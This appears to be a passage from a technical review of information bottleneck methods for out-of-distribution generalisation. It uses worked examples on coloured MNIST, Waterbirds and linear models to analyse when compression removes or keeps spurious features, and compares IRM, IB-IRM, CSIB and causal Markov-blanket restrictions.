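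A later method comes closer to combining compression with sparsity. *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (2026) combines a bottleneck, based on a different estimate of mutual information, with gates that block some of the network's channels. The method significantly outperformed ordinary training and an earlier sparse method on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, and iWildCam, another collection of wildlife photographs. But it also mixes the visual styles of training images, which weakens the link between style and label before any compression. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the bottleneck alone.

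### Do short codes favour causes?

Some researchers argue more broadly that efficient compression leads to stable features, and sometimes to causal ones. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, use this argument to explain why brains and artificial networks develop similar representations. They measure the codelength of the labels, the number of bits needed to record them given the model's predictions. Recording a label takes few bits when the model confidently predicts it and many when the model confidently predicts a different one.

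Their example has two recurring contexts. One feature equals the label in both. A shortcut feature equals the label in one context and its opposite in the other, and the model isn't given the context. If the contexts are equally common, a model that uses only the shortcut can do no better than chance, so it needs one bit per label, or 1,000 bits for 1,000 labels. A model that uses the stable feature needs bits only to learn the rule, and in simple cases that number grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels.

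A model could also keep the shortcut and store a separate correction for each context, but its description would get longer with every new context. If the stable rule takes 50 more bits to describe than the shortcut, and each correction takes 5 bits, the stable rule gives the shorter description once there are more than ten contexts.

This argument holds only if the shortcut sometimes fails in the data that the model compresses. If the training data come from one unchanging distribution in which the shortcut always works, the shortcut has no extra codelength. Dittrich and Kinne accept this limit and say that passively observing a single stationary distribution is generally not enough to identify causal mechanisms.

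Stable features need not be causal. A hidden common cause, or a camera artefact shared by all the photographs, can keep a feature correlated with the label in every environment a model encounters. Dittrich and Kinne expect compression to favour causal mechanisms only if the environment consists of roughly separate mechanisms and the shifts change them independently, as when the lighting changes but an animal's shape doesn't. They propose ways to test this prediction, which remains a hypothesis.

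An argument about the description length of rules also doesn't apply directly to a bottleneck, because the penalty on I(X;Z) doesn't measure how complicated the encoder's rule is.

### The cost of removing a feature

Compression can also discard useful features. *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) warns that a tight bottleneck keeps the dominant features but loses subtle ones, while a loose bottleneck lets in noise. Discarding the background can also cause problems, even when the background doesn't help identify the animal. *Domain Feature Collapse* argues that a model whose code contains nothing about the setting will struggle to recognise inputs from unfamiliar settings.

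Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even if the core features determine the target exactly and remain intact. Khani and Liang (2020) demonstrate this with linear regression in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. In one of their examples, three core features determine both the target, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the spurious feature, s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so y = 2 and s = 1.

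Many sets of weights fit this example, and the model uses the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent tends to find. Without s, the weight on z₁ is 2 and the weights on z₂ and z₃ are 0. With s, the weights on z₁ and s are 1 each, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Since s depends on all three core features, the model with s in effect predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. Its effective weight on z₂ is correct, whereas the model without s misses the effect of z₂. Its effective weight on z₃ has the wrong sign, and the resulting error is twice that of the model without s. Removing s therefore increases the error for groups that differ mainly in z₂ and reduces it for groups that differ mainly in z₃.

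Khani and Liang work out the exact conditions for noise-free regression with fewer training examples than features. The training data then leave some combinations of the core features untested, and the spurious feature influences what the model assumes about them. Removing it increases the error if two conditions hold:

- The spurious feature and the target are related in the same direction in the untested combinations, weighted by how common these are at test time, as in the combinations that the training data cover.
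- The model's weight on the spurious feature isn't too large.

This can still happen when the data is balanced so that the spurious feature s is independent of the target. It would not happen if the training data covered every combination, because the model without s would then learn the target exactly.

The result is consistent with Theorem 4 because the two make different assumptions about the test data. In Khani and Liang's regression, s keeps its relation to the core features at test time, while Ahuja and colleagues allow that relation to change arbitrarily. A spurious feature can therefore help until a shift makes it misleading.

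Khani and Liang found both effects in neural networks. They trained networks to detect lipstick in celebrity photographs, with earrings as the spurious feature, and to detect toxic comments, with words for social groups as the spurious features. They also used a synthetic set of paired images. Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy, but the effect on individual groups ranged from a gain of 30% to a loss of 7%. Networks that kept the feature became much less accurate when the researchers changed its value at test time.

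Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. Suppose a core feature and two spurious features all equal 1 in the only training example, and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit this example are two thirds on each feature. Removing one spurious feature raises the weight on the other to 1. In the celebrity photographs, removing hair colour made the network less robust to changes in earrings.

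Khani and Liang used robust self-training, which also uses unlabelled data, to avoid much of the loss in accuracy. The resulting model had about the same average accuracy as the one that kept the spurious feature and was robust to changes in that feature. Unlike a bottleneck, this method requires the researchers to know which feature to remove.

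## When compression keeps the spurious feature

Ahuja and colleagues assumed that the core features are fully informative when they proved their guarantee for compression. If the core features are only partially informative, the spurious feature can improve prediction in training, and a bottleneck may then keep it. The core features are only partially informative in the original coloured MNIST data set, which Arjovsky and colleagues built to show how ordinary training fails, because its labels are deliberately noisy.

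*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) uses a dataset of coloured digits split into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The label matches the digit's group in 75% of pictures in every environment. Each picture is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 90% of pictures in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the test pictures.

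### A shortcut that predicts better than the core feature

Colour matches the label 85% of the time on average across the two training environments, so it carries 0.39 bits of information about the label. Shape (the digit's group) carries 0.19 bits.

Colour and shape point to different labels in 32.5% of the training pictures. Colour is right in about 65% of those pictures, because the odds of colour rather than shape being right are 0.85 × 0.25 to 0.15 × 0.75. The most accurate classifier on the training data therefore follows colour in every picture, and shape affects only its confidence.

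The table compares five codes without random noise, assuming the input consists only of colour and shape. The "agreement" code records the label when the two features agree and otherwise records only that they conflict.

| Code Z | I(X;Z) in bits | I(Z;Y) in bits | Training accuracy | Accuracy when colour reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 1.91 | 0.489 | 85% | 10% |
| Agreement | 1.58 | 0.466 | 80% | 42.5% |
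| Colour only | 1 | 0.390 | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 1 | 0.189 | 75% | 75% |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The colour code and the shape code are the same length, but the colour code predicts better. It therefore scores higher at every β, and a one-bit code encodes colour.

More compression doesn't steadily improve accuracy after the reversal. Among these five codes, the full copy scores best for β below 0.07, the agreement code from 0.07 to 0.13, colour alone from 0.13 to 0.39, and the constant above that. As β rises, accuracy after the reversal goes from 10% to 42.5%, back to 10%, and then to 50%. It never reaches the 75% that shape alone would give.

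Experimental results match this calculation. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2024) studied a device that compresses a picture and sends the code over a noisy wireless channel to a server, which classifies it. The experiments used the same proportions of colour and label noise. Across six levels of channel quality, ordinary training scored between 11% and 20% when the link between colour and label reversed, and VIB scored between 13% and 18%. The settings were chosen using data from the test distribution, which should have favoured the bottleneck, but the highest β tried was 0.01.

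A clearer channel at test time reduced both methods' accuracy on coloured MNIST. Li and colleagues attribute this to the misleading colour information reaching the server more reliably. The bottleneck did somewhat better on a second data set, which shows objects on coloured backgrounds and has only 10% label noise. It scored 71% to 75%, compared with 65% to 72% for ordinary training.

The variance penalty that Ahuja and colleagues used as a substitute for compression had a larger effect on the original coloured MNIST, raising accuracy from 16.84% to 50.24%. But guessing between the two labels would score 50%, so the result is consistent with a model that had stopped using colour without learning to use shape. On a synthetic classification task with partially informative core features and six training environments, the penalty lowered average error from 0.33 to 0.26, with large differences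 between runs. A model trained without the spurious correlation had an error of 0.01.

Their theory predicts these weak results. In linear regression with partially informative core features, compression alone fails if the spurious features are correlated with the noise in the target in at least one training environment (Theorem 4). This holds even when there are enough environments for a method that compares environments to succeed.

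### Core features that take more bits

In another of their examples, the core features also take more bits to record than the spurious one. Two core bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR rule), except that noise flips it with probability q. The spurious bit copies the label with a smaller error rate, c.

The error rates from coloured MNIST give q = 0.25 and c = 0.15. Recording both core bits then takes 2 bits and provides 0.19 bits of information about the label, while recording the spurious bit takes 1 bit and provides 0.39. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck would exclude the core features.

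An encoder that computes the XOR itself could store the answer in 1 bit. The spurious bit would still score better because it makes fewer errors, so the conclusion holds even for this more capable encoder.

Whether compression removes a spurious feature also depends on where the feature comes from. Ahuja and colleagues describe a problem with one core bit and two spurious bits, one a noisy copy of the core bit and the other a noisy copy of the label. Once the code contains the core bit, the copy of the core bit adds no information about the label, so compression can remove it, as in the earlier two-bit example. The copy of the label still adds information because it also reflects label noise that the core bit cannot predict. In the photographs of cows and camels, a background that depends only on the species would be a copy of the core feature. But if labellers look at the background when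 the animal is blurred, the background affects the label directly and carries information about it that the visible shape doesn't.

### Features that never disagree in training

As in the two-bit example with a perfect correlation, compression cannot favour either colour or shape if the two match in every training picture. A code that copies colour and a code that copies shape are identical on the training inputs, so they have the same I(X;Z) and the same I(Z;Y). Squaring the compression term or adding a prior that favours short codes doesn't break the tie, because those penalties also depend only on the codes of the training inputs.

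The choice between the two features depends on something outside the objective, such as the network's architecture, its initial weights or the way gradient descent learns. Federici and colleagues give the example of photographs in which cows always stand on grass and camels always stand on sand. They point out that a network can't be expected to extract the animal's features, especially when the background is much easier to identify. Comparing photographs from several locations doesn't help if the pattern is the same in every location.

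In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (2022), Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues tested a shortcut that always works in training. They added a small white patch to the corner of every even MNIST digit and trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones. They used a mathematical model of infinitely wide networks to calculate a tractable upper bound on I(X;Z). This bound rose and then fell sharply, and they interpret the fall as the point where the network began to rely on the patch. The loss on digits without patches increased after that point.

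Adnan and colleagues also varied the share of even digits with the patch from 50% to 100%. The final value of the bound fell as the patch became more reliable. They found a similar pattern in celebrity photographs where hair colour matched the label.

The experiments show that a low I(X;Z) is poor evidence that a network has avoided shortcuts. They do not show that compressing a code causes a network to take shortcuts, because the networks had no compression penalty.

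### Losing a backup

Even if a bottleneck keeps the right feature, discarding a redundant one may remove a useful backup. *Information Retention via Learning Supplemental Features* (Xie and Li, 2024) illustrates this with six training examples, each with four input variables. In all six, the first two variables sum to 2 when the label is "true" and 3 when it is "false". The third and fourth variables each carry 0.46 bits about the label, but a bottleneck that keeps the sum drops both because the sum already determines the label.

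In a later test example, the sum is 4, a value that never occurred in training. The third variable is 1, which always occurred with "true" in training, and the fourth is 2, which occurred with "true" in three cases out of four. A model that had kept either variable could make a reasonable guess, but a model that kept only the sum would have no basis for one.

Their method first trains half of the code in the usual way. It then finds the 5% of the input that this half relies on most, and trains the second half to predict the label from the rest of the input. They trained a language model to rate Yelp reviews, froze most of it, and fitted a new final layer for each of seven related tasks. The method had the highest accuracy on all seven. An ordinary bottleneck gave lower accuracy than no bottleneck on three of them, including 83.9% against 86.5% on a set of film reviews.

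These results do not show that compression is harmful in general. Xie and Li apply a weak bottleneck to both halves of their code, and removing it lowered accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 75.5% to 71.3% when they had only 50 training examples. The tests also use new kinds of review rather than reversing a known shortcut. The results support keeping several predictive features, but some of those may be spurious.

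A backup could also help developers repair a model that has learned a shortcut. Suppose they collect new coloured MNIST pictures in which colour is random, and retrain only the decoder. The new decoder can reach 75% accuracy if the code contains both colour and shape, but no more than 50% if the encoder has discarded shape and kept only colour.

### Why discarding information is not enough

Federici and colleagues provide a general way to separate the benefits of discarding information from its costs. Let T record whether an example comes from the training or the test distribution. They split the total shift, I(XY;T), into two parts:

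I(XY;T) = I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X).

The first part is covariate shift, a change in how common different inputs are. The second is concept shift, a change in the probability of each label for the same input. In coloured MNIST, a green picture of a 7 has a different label distribution after the reversal, which is concept shift.

They measure a model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the model's predictions. If α is the smaller of the two distributions' shares of the data, then

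training error + test error ≥ I(Y;T|X) / (1 − α).

In coloured MNIST, the test environment makes up a third of the data and the concept shift is 0.219 nats, so any model's training and test errors add up to at least 0.33 nats. A model that fits the training distribution perfectly must therefore have a test error of at least 0.33 nats.

For a code without random noise, they divide the test error into two terms:

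test error = I(X;Y|Z) + D_KL[p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z)],

with both terms calculated on the test distribution. The first is the predictive information that the code has lost. The second, which they call latent test error, measures how far the decoder's predictions q(y|z) are from the true label probabilities for that code. For a noisy code, the sum is an upper bound on the test error.

The table applies this to coloured MNIST, assuming that the decoder fits the training data perfectly. All values are in nats.

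| Code Z | Concept shift given Z | Information lost | Latent test error | Total test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 0.219 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Colour only | 0.283 | 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Shape only | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |

The test error rises when the code discards shape, because the decoder then makes more confident predictions from colour. Discarding colour removes most of the error, even though it loses more information than discarding shape. A code that discards everything has the second-lowest test error, because its decoder always gives a probability of 50%, whatever the colour.

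The calculation illustrates why Federici and colleagues call discarding information "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for reducing concept shift in the code. A code that discards no information, together with the best decoder, reproduces the training posterior and its errors, so some information has to go. But discarding information is not enough, because the bottleneck penalises information about colour and shape alike, and the prediction term rewards whichever predicts better in training.

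### The bottleneck on three versions of coloured MNIST

Federici and colleagues tested the bottleneck on the original coloured MNIST and on two variants. Some digits are more common in some environments in the first variant, and some labels are in the second. In both variants, the concept shift is 0.238 nats given the whole picture, 0.306 given only colour, and zero given only the digit. A code that keeps only colour therefore increases the shift in these variants too.

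They first optimised the exact objective for all 20 combinations of digit and colour, which are few enough to calculate the information directly. They then trained a VIB network on the pictures. For both, they tracked how training and test error changed as compression increased.

On the original data set, two criteria that use environment labels reduced test error while keeping more predictive information than a constant code. No such success was reported for the bottleneck. But on the variant with uneven digits, two of the environment-based criteria did no better than discarding information blindly with VIB. Environment labels therefore help only when the method suits how the data were generated.

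The VIB network also followed a different path from the exact bottleneck on the original data. The researchers explain that, without further constraints, the architecture influences whether the network discards colour, digit or handwriting style. But a convolutional encoder gave results consistent with those from their fully connected one. They conclude that the objective mattered more than the architecture, though two small encoders are too few to settle the question.

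The training schedule may also matter. Each network trained for 3,000 steps without compression, and the penalty then increased gradually. This gave the network time to learn both colour and shape before the penalty encouraged it to discard information. A penalty applied from the first step might have a different effect.

### Does colour win because it has lower entropy?

Li and colleagues give a different reason why a bottleneck may use colour as a shortcut: colour has lower entropy than the digit's shape. This is true of the raw features. Colour has 1 bit of entropy, the digit's identity has 3.32 bits, and the exact strokes have many more.

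But a code can record whether a digit is 5 or above in 1 bit, just as it can record "cow" or "camel" without describing the animal's anatomy. Colour also takes 1 bit, and on coloured MNIST the code keeps colour because it predicts the training labels better.

To distinguish these explanations, suppose the two features swapped strengths, so that shape matched the label 85% of the time and colour 75%. At every β, an encoder that stores only the digit's group would score better than one that stores colour, because both codes take 1 bit and the group predicts the label better. If the encoder had to store the digit's identity instead, shape would take 3.32 bits, and storing colour would score better once β exceeded about 0.09. Low entropy therefore gives the shortcut an advantage only if the encoder cannot reduce the core feature to the information needed to predict the label.

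Real networks may fall between these two encoders. In the experiments by Adnan and colleagues, the shortest sufficient code took 1 bit with or without the white patch, because the task was to tell odd from even. Yet the networks trained without the patch ended training with a higher bound on I(X;Z), so they may have kept more detail than they needed. If the same happens in a network with a bottleneck, its shape code will incur a higher penalty than its patch code until the network learns to drop the extra detail. The entropy argument could therefore describe an obstacle during training even though it is wrong about the best possible code.

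### Spurious features often come first

Compression can only select among features that the network has learned, so the order of learning matters. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained an image network on Waterbirds. Every few epochs, they measured its output for landbirds on land, separately for the full picture, the bird alone, and the background alone. The output for the background levelled off much sooner than the output for the bird.

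They also prove a result for an idealised, very wide network. Let α be the share of training examples that follow the spurious correlation. If the strength of the spurious feature multiplied by 2α − 1 exceeds the strength of the core feature, the expected outputs favour the spurious feature for a period early in training. During that period, the loss is below 0.69 nats on examples that follow the correlation and above 0.69 on examples that break it, where 0.69 nats is the loss from giving each label a probability of one half.

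For Waterbirds, α is 0.95 and 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the condition holds when the bird feature is less than 90% as strong as the background feature. Fazla and Hashemi leave strength as an unknown, so the theorem cannot predict from a data set alone which feature the network will learn first.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied how a spurious feature delays learning of the core feature. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. In one set-up, the label is the product of 10 of these values (the core feature), and the spurious feature is the product of 4 others, which is much easier to learn. The spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction λ of the examples. The core feature took longer to learn when the spurious feature was simpler or when λ was higher.

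In their theory, once the network has made the best use of the spurious feature, the gradient that trains the core feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) of its value without the correlation. This slows learning, because the gradient falls to 36% of that value when λ is 0.9 and 4% when λ is 0.99. Even at 0.99, a network with an unlimited supply of new examples eventually learned the core feature perfectly. With limited data, slower learning led to worse results.

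The network can also learn the core and spurious features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues saw this when both features were functions that a network can learn in stages, with each stage making the next one easier.

### And sometimes they stay

The spurious feature can remain in the network after the core feature has made it unnecessary. Qiu and colleagues found that separate groups of neurons learned the two features. When λ was high, the neurons for the spurious feature kept their large weights through extended training, even with a weight penalty. When λ was about 0.6, the spurious feature faded as the network learned the core feature.

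They explain this with the usual classification loss, which always falls as confidence in the correct label rises. Unless the network is already completely confident in the core feature, the spurious feature can add confidence on examples where the two agree. When agreement is common, this gain outweighs the harm on the other examples.

An information bottleneck might help here because the core feature in these experiments fully determines the label. If λ is 0.9 and the code already contains the spurious bit, adding the core bit takes another 0.47 bits and provides 0.47 more bits about the label, which improves the score at any β below 1. The spurious bit then adds no information about the label, so dropping it improves the score further.

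In coloured MNIST, adding shape to a code that already contains colour takes 0.91 bits and provides only 0.10 more bits of information about the label. Adding shape is therefore worthwhile only if β is below about 0.11. Colour remains useful even after shape is added. If the network learns colour first, it is unlikely to add shape under a stronger penalty.

### Would a separate code length for each input help?

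SparC-IB could in principle treat inputs that break the correlation differently from the rest. The argument below is based on SparC-IB's objective, not on experiments.

In Waterbirds, the first coordinate probably encodes the background, because the background predicts the label in most images and networks tend to learn it early. If so, and if the decoder assigns 95% probability to the label that matches the background, the loss is 0.05 nats for birds on their usual background and 3.0 nats for the others.

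A second coordinate that identified the bird could remove almost all of that loss. Suppose this coordinate has a penalty of 0.8 nats, as in the earlier worked example, and β is 0.08. The weighted penalty is then 0.064 nats, ignoring the separate penalty on code length. This is more than the coordinate would reduce the loss for a bird on its usual background, but much less than it would for a bird on the wrong one. Fazla and Hashemi's theorem suggests the same pattern, since the examples that break the correlation have higher loss early in training.

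The model might therefore learn short codes for typical images and longer codes for exceptions. If it could recognise the exceptions reliably, it would also classify them correctly after the backgrounds reversed. An ordinary VIB network could do much the same, so this advantage would not be unique to SparC-IB.

But the encoder has to choose the code length from the image alone, and to detect that a waterbird is on land, it must already recognise the waterbird. An encoder that can do this could put the bird in the first coordinate, leave out the background, and use a short code for every image. This would score better, so a code that starts with the background is at best a local optimum. Only 240 training images break the correlation, and a network might memorise them instead of learning to recognise birds in general.

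In coloured MNIST, longer codes for pictures whose colour and shape conflict would not change the predicted labels. If the first coordinate contains colour, adding shape improves the expected log-likelihood by 0.118 nats when the features conflict and by 0.044 nats when they agree. With the same penalty of 0.8 nats, the second coordinate is worth adding only for the conflicting pictures when β is between about 0.06 and 0.15. For those pictures, adding shape lowers the decoder's confidence in the label associated with the colour from 85% to 65%. The decoder still chooses that label, so accuracy still falls to 10% when the correlation between colour and label reverses.

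If colour and shape always agree in training, no picture needs a longer code to record an exception to the correlation. The first coordinate can encode either feature, and training doesn't push the model to encode the other as well.

Letting code length vary by input therefore seems most likely to help when the core feature is fully informative and the training data include some exceptions. A fixed-size code can also remove the spurious feature then, so any benefit would have to come from easier training. Researchers could test the mechanism described here by training SparC-IB on Waterbirds and comparing code lengths for the 240 exceptions with those for the other images. If the exceptions did not get longer codes, the mechanism would not be operating.

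## What extra information separates spurious from core features

A bottleneck selects features by how well they predict the training labels, but a single training distribution doesn't determine which features will still predict the labels after the distribution shifts. Any method that separates core from spurious features therefore needs more information. Researchers have tried using data from several environments, people's answers about altered inputs, causal graphs, additional tasks, and pairs of answers that should receive equal scores.

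### Two rules that fit the same data

If new environments can differ from the training data in any way, no method can guarantee accuracy in them, because for any classifier there is a possible environment where every label is the opposite of the classifier's answer. Ahuja and colleagues therefore assume that the rule linking core features to labels stays fixed. Their Theorem 2 shows that this assumption alone is not enough to guarantee accuracy in classification.

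The theorem concerns the linear classification problem described earlier, where the rule is a flat boundary (hyperplane) in the space of core features. The training values are bounded and leave a gap between the two classes, but new environments may contain values outside the training range. Every deterministic algorithm's error then exceeds the unavoidable label noise in at least one environment.

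Suppose two numbers describe an animal's shape, one for its hump and one for its neck. In training, every camel is at (1, 1) and every cow is at (−1, −1). One linear rule labels an animal "camel" if the hump number is positive, and another if the neck number is positive. Both rules classify all the training animals correctly, but they disagree about an animal at (1, −1). The training data are the same whichever rule is true, so a learning algorithm returns the same rule in both cases and mislabels the new animal in one of them. The algorithm needs examples on which the two rules disagree, and more animals at the two original points would not help.

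This example has no spurious features. A bottleneck that had removed the background perfectly would still face the same problem.

Linear regression can do without support overlap because the training data contain target values that are exact up to noise, and enough of those values determine the slope of the line everywhere. Class labels show only which side of the boundary an input is on, so the guarantees for linear classifiers need support overlap or the weaker condition that Deng and Jia propose.

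### Comparing environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits a model into a representation Φ, which extracts features, and a classifier w, which predicts the label from them. It looks for stable features by minimising the average error across training environments while requiring the same w to be optimal in each one.

In the original coloured MNIST, colour is 90% reliable in one training environment and 80% in the other. The best colour-only classifier gives its predictions log-odds of ln 9 = 2.20 in the first environment and ln 4 = 1.39 in the second, so no colour-only classifier is best in both. Shape is 75% reliable throughout, so the best shape-only classifier has log-odds of ln 3 = 1.10 in both. The constraint that one classifier be best in both environments therefore rules out colour but allows shape.

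This works only if the loss depends on the predicted probabilities. If the loss only counts mistakes, "follow the colour" is the best colour-only rule in both environments, so colour passes the test.

The constraint is hard to impose on a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They multiply the classifier's output by a dummy number fixed at 1, calculate the slope of each environment's loss with respect to that number, and square it. A colour-only classifier with 85% confidence is underconfident in the first environment and overconfident in the second, so the slopes are −0.087 and +0.087. These cancel in the average loss, so ordinary training leaves the confidence at 85%, but their squares don't cancel. For a shape-only classifier with 75% confidence, both slopes are zero.

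Ahuja and colleagues' combined method, IB-IRM, adds compression. Among the predictors that are accurate enough and optimal in every training environment, it chooses the one whose output has the least entropy. In practice it minimises

Σ_e [R_e + λ (slope_e)² + γ Var(Φ)],

where R_e is the average loss in environment e, slope_e is the slope just described, and Var(Φ) is the variance penalty that replaces entropy. The weights λ and γ set the strength of the two penalties.

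Compression and the invariance constraint remove different spurious features. In the earlier problem with one core bit and two spurious bits, compression can remove the noisy copy of the core bit but not the noisy copy of the label. The invariance constraint excludes the copy of the label, whose error rate varies between environments, but allows the copy of the core bit.

Theorem 4 also covers linear regression with partially informative core features, where compression alone can fail. By comparing environments, both IRM and IB-IRM find a predictor that works in every environment, provided that the environments differ sufficiently from one another and there are more than twice as many environments as input dimensions. For a ten-dimensional input, the second condition requires at least 21 environments. Compression adds nothing to the guarantee here, because IRM succeeds without it.

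Ahuja and colleagues tested the methods with far fewer environments. Example 1 is a regression task in which the target causes the spurious features and the amount of noise varies between environments. Example 3 is the synthetic classification task with partially informative features. Ahuja and colleagues call the original coloured MNIST "anti-causal" because the label determines the colour.

| Task and measure | Training environments | Ordinary training | Variance penalty | IRM | IB-IRM | No spurious correlation |
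|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, squared error | 3 | 13.36 | 12.96 | 11.15 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
| Example 1, squared error | 6 | 33.74 | 32.03 | 23.04 | 25.66 | 22.21 |
| Example 3, error rate | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Example 3, error rate | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Anti-causal coloured MNIST, accuracy | 2 | 16.84% | 50.24% | 66.98% | 67.67% | – |

On coloured MNIST, IRM and IB-IRM, which both compare environments, came fairly close to the 75% accuracy that shape alone allows. IB-IRM beat IRM by 0.7 points, less than the standard deviation between runs. On the two synthetic tasks IB-IRM did no better than IRM, so the benefit seems to come from comparing environments rather than from compression.

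With three environments, every method had an error rate close to guessing on Example 3, while a model trained without the spurious correlation made almost no mistakes. Using six environments helped, but the standard deviation of IRM's error was 0.18, larger than its average error. Results for Example 1 with six environments also varied greatly between runs, because some of the added environments had much noisier targets.

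Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when developers don't know whether the core features are fully informative. That advice looks risky in practice. In Example 2, where the core features are fully informative, IB-IRM had an error rate of 0.43 with six environments, compared with 0.02 for the variance penalty alone. They also acknowledge that other researchers have criticised IRM's penalty for failing in non-linear models and being hard to tune.

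Deng and Jia's results support that criticism. Their coloured MNIST had the same proportions of colour and label noise, but IRM reached only 20.39% and IB-IRM 43.84%, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. The method's success therefore depends heavily on training details. It also depends on how the data were generated, since Federici and colleagues found that no single criterion suited all their versions of coloured MNIST.

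### Asking about altered inputs

Deng and Jia built a small example in which IB-IRM prefers the spurious feature even with two training environments to compare. The core feature equals the spurious feature plus noise, and the label is 1 if the core feature is positive.

| Environment | Spurious feature | Core feature | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | −2 | −3 or −1 | 0 |
| Second training environment | 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 |
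| New environment | 1 | −1 or 3 | 0 or 1 |

A classifier that uses the sign of the spurious feature makes no training errors, so it is optimal in both environments and satisfies the invariance constraint. Within each environment, the spurious feature is constant and has zero entropy, while the core feature takes two equally likely values and has an entropy of one bit. IB-IRM therefore selects the spurious feature. In the new environment the classifier always predicts 1 and is wrong half the time. Theorem 2 doesn't explain this failure, because both of the new core values also occurred in training.

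The example depends on the linear representations that Deng and Jia study. A non-linear encoder could keep only the core feature's sign, which is also constant within each training environment. The objective would then score the two features equally, so it would still give no reason to choose the core feature.

Deng and Jia prove that IB-IRM fails whenever the spurious features linearly separate the two classes across all training environments and have lower entropy than the core features in each environment. They expect such separation to be common in images, because images have many more dimensions than a developer is likely to have training environments.

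Their remedy, the counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck (CSIB), asks a person to label altered examples:

1. Train a classifier with the entropy penalty, without using environment labels.
2. Separate the directions of the input that the classifier uses from those it ignores.
3. Take one training example and make two altered copies. Set the directions in use to a large negative value in one copy and a large positive value in the other, and leave the rest unchanged.
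4. Ask a person to label both copies. If the labels differ, keep the classifier. If they are the same, remove the directions it used and start again.

In the example above, the first classifier uses the spurious feature. Changing that feature while leaving the core feature at −3 doesn't change the correct label, so the method discards it. The second classifier uses the core feature, and changing that feature does change the correct label. For cows and camels, the equivalent question would be whether an animal is still a cow after someone replaces the green ground with beige.

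Deng and Jia prove that CSIB works for several kinds of spurious correlation, even with data from one environment. In a synthetic test with one environment, where the core features had higher entropy than the spurious ones, CSIB had an error rate of 0.00, compared with 0.40 for ordinary training and 0.46 for IB-IRM. On coloured MNIST it reached 60.03%.

The test can fail if the classifier uses a mixture of core and spurious features, because changing the mixture changes the label and the method would then keep the spurious part too. The method relies on the entropy penalty to prevent such mixtures, and Deng and Jia attribute some of their remaining errors to using variance instead of true entropy. The guarantee covers only linear models. Applying the method to photographs would require altered images that a person could still label.

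### Restricting the inputs with a causal graph

A causal graph can show which features to exclude before compression begins. In this graph, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A target's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once the values of everything in the blanket are known, the remaining variables add no information about the target.

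Javidian (2026), in *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation*, gives the bottleneck only the variables in the target's Markov blanket. In the main example, a few stable causes determine the target, apart from some noise, and a large block of proxy variables also depends on those causes. The proxies correlate positively with the target in the training data but negatively in the new data. They are neither causes nor effects of the target, so the blanket contains only the stable causes.

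Javidian used a Gaussian bottleneck, which has an exact solution when relationships are linear and the noise is Gaussian. It keeps the combinations of inputs that correlate most strongly with the target. On the new data, the mean absolute error was 0.82 with the blanket and 7.96 with all the variables. The corresponding R² values were 0.82 and −15.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always predicting the average.

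The gap must come from how the experiment estimated the bottleneck, perhaps from having too little data for so many proxies. Javidian instead says that the proxies dominate a tight bottleneck, but the same paper proves that, in the linear Gaussian case, restricting the bottleneck to the blanket loses nothing and doesn't change the best predictor. The stable causes are fully informative, so with unlimited data the unrestricted bottleneck would give the proxies no weight, and reversing them would do no harm. The blanket is therefore useful when data is limited, but the result doesn't show that the ideal bottleneck favours the proxies.

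A Markov blanket can contain spurious features, because it includes effects of the target. In coloured MNIST the label determines the colour, so colour belongs to the blanket, and restricting features to the blanket would not remove it. The method must also assume that the target's relationship to its blanket is the same in the old and new data. If the effects are unstable, Javidian suggests using only the direct causes.

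The user must supply the blanket or estimate it from the training data with conditional-independence tests. This is practical for a table of medical measurements, but a photograph consists of pixels rather than variables such as "shape" and "ground". Javidian also recommends comparing prediction errors on the old and new data to check the stability assumption. That check requires some target values from the new data, but the method is meant to work without them.

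Even the right inputs don't guarantee a good predictor. Javidian also trained predictors on protein data from immune cells that had received one stimulus and tested them on cells that had received another. For the protein PKA, the Gaussian bottleneck had an R² of 0.46, while a neural bottleneck with the same restriction had −4.67.

### Sparsity across tasks and variables

Removing a spurious feature is easier if the code stores it separately, but prediction alone doesn't require this. Suppose the number s describes an animal's shape and the number b describes the background. A code containing s + b and s − b holds the same information as one containing s and b. A decoder can recover either feature from the mixed code, so predictions can be equally good.

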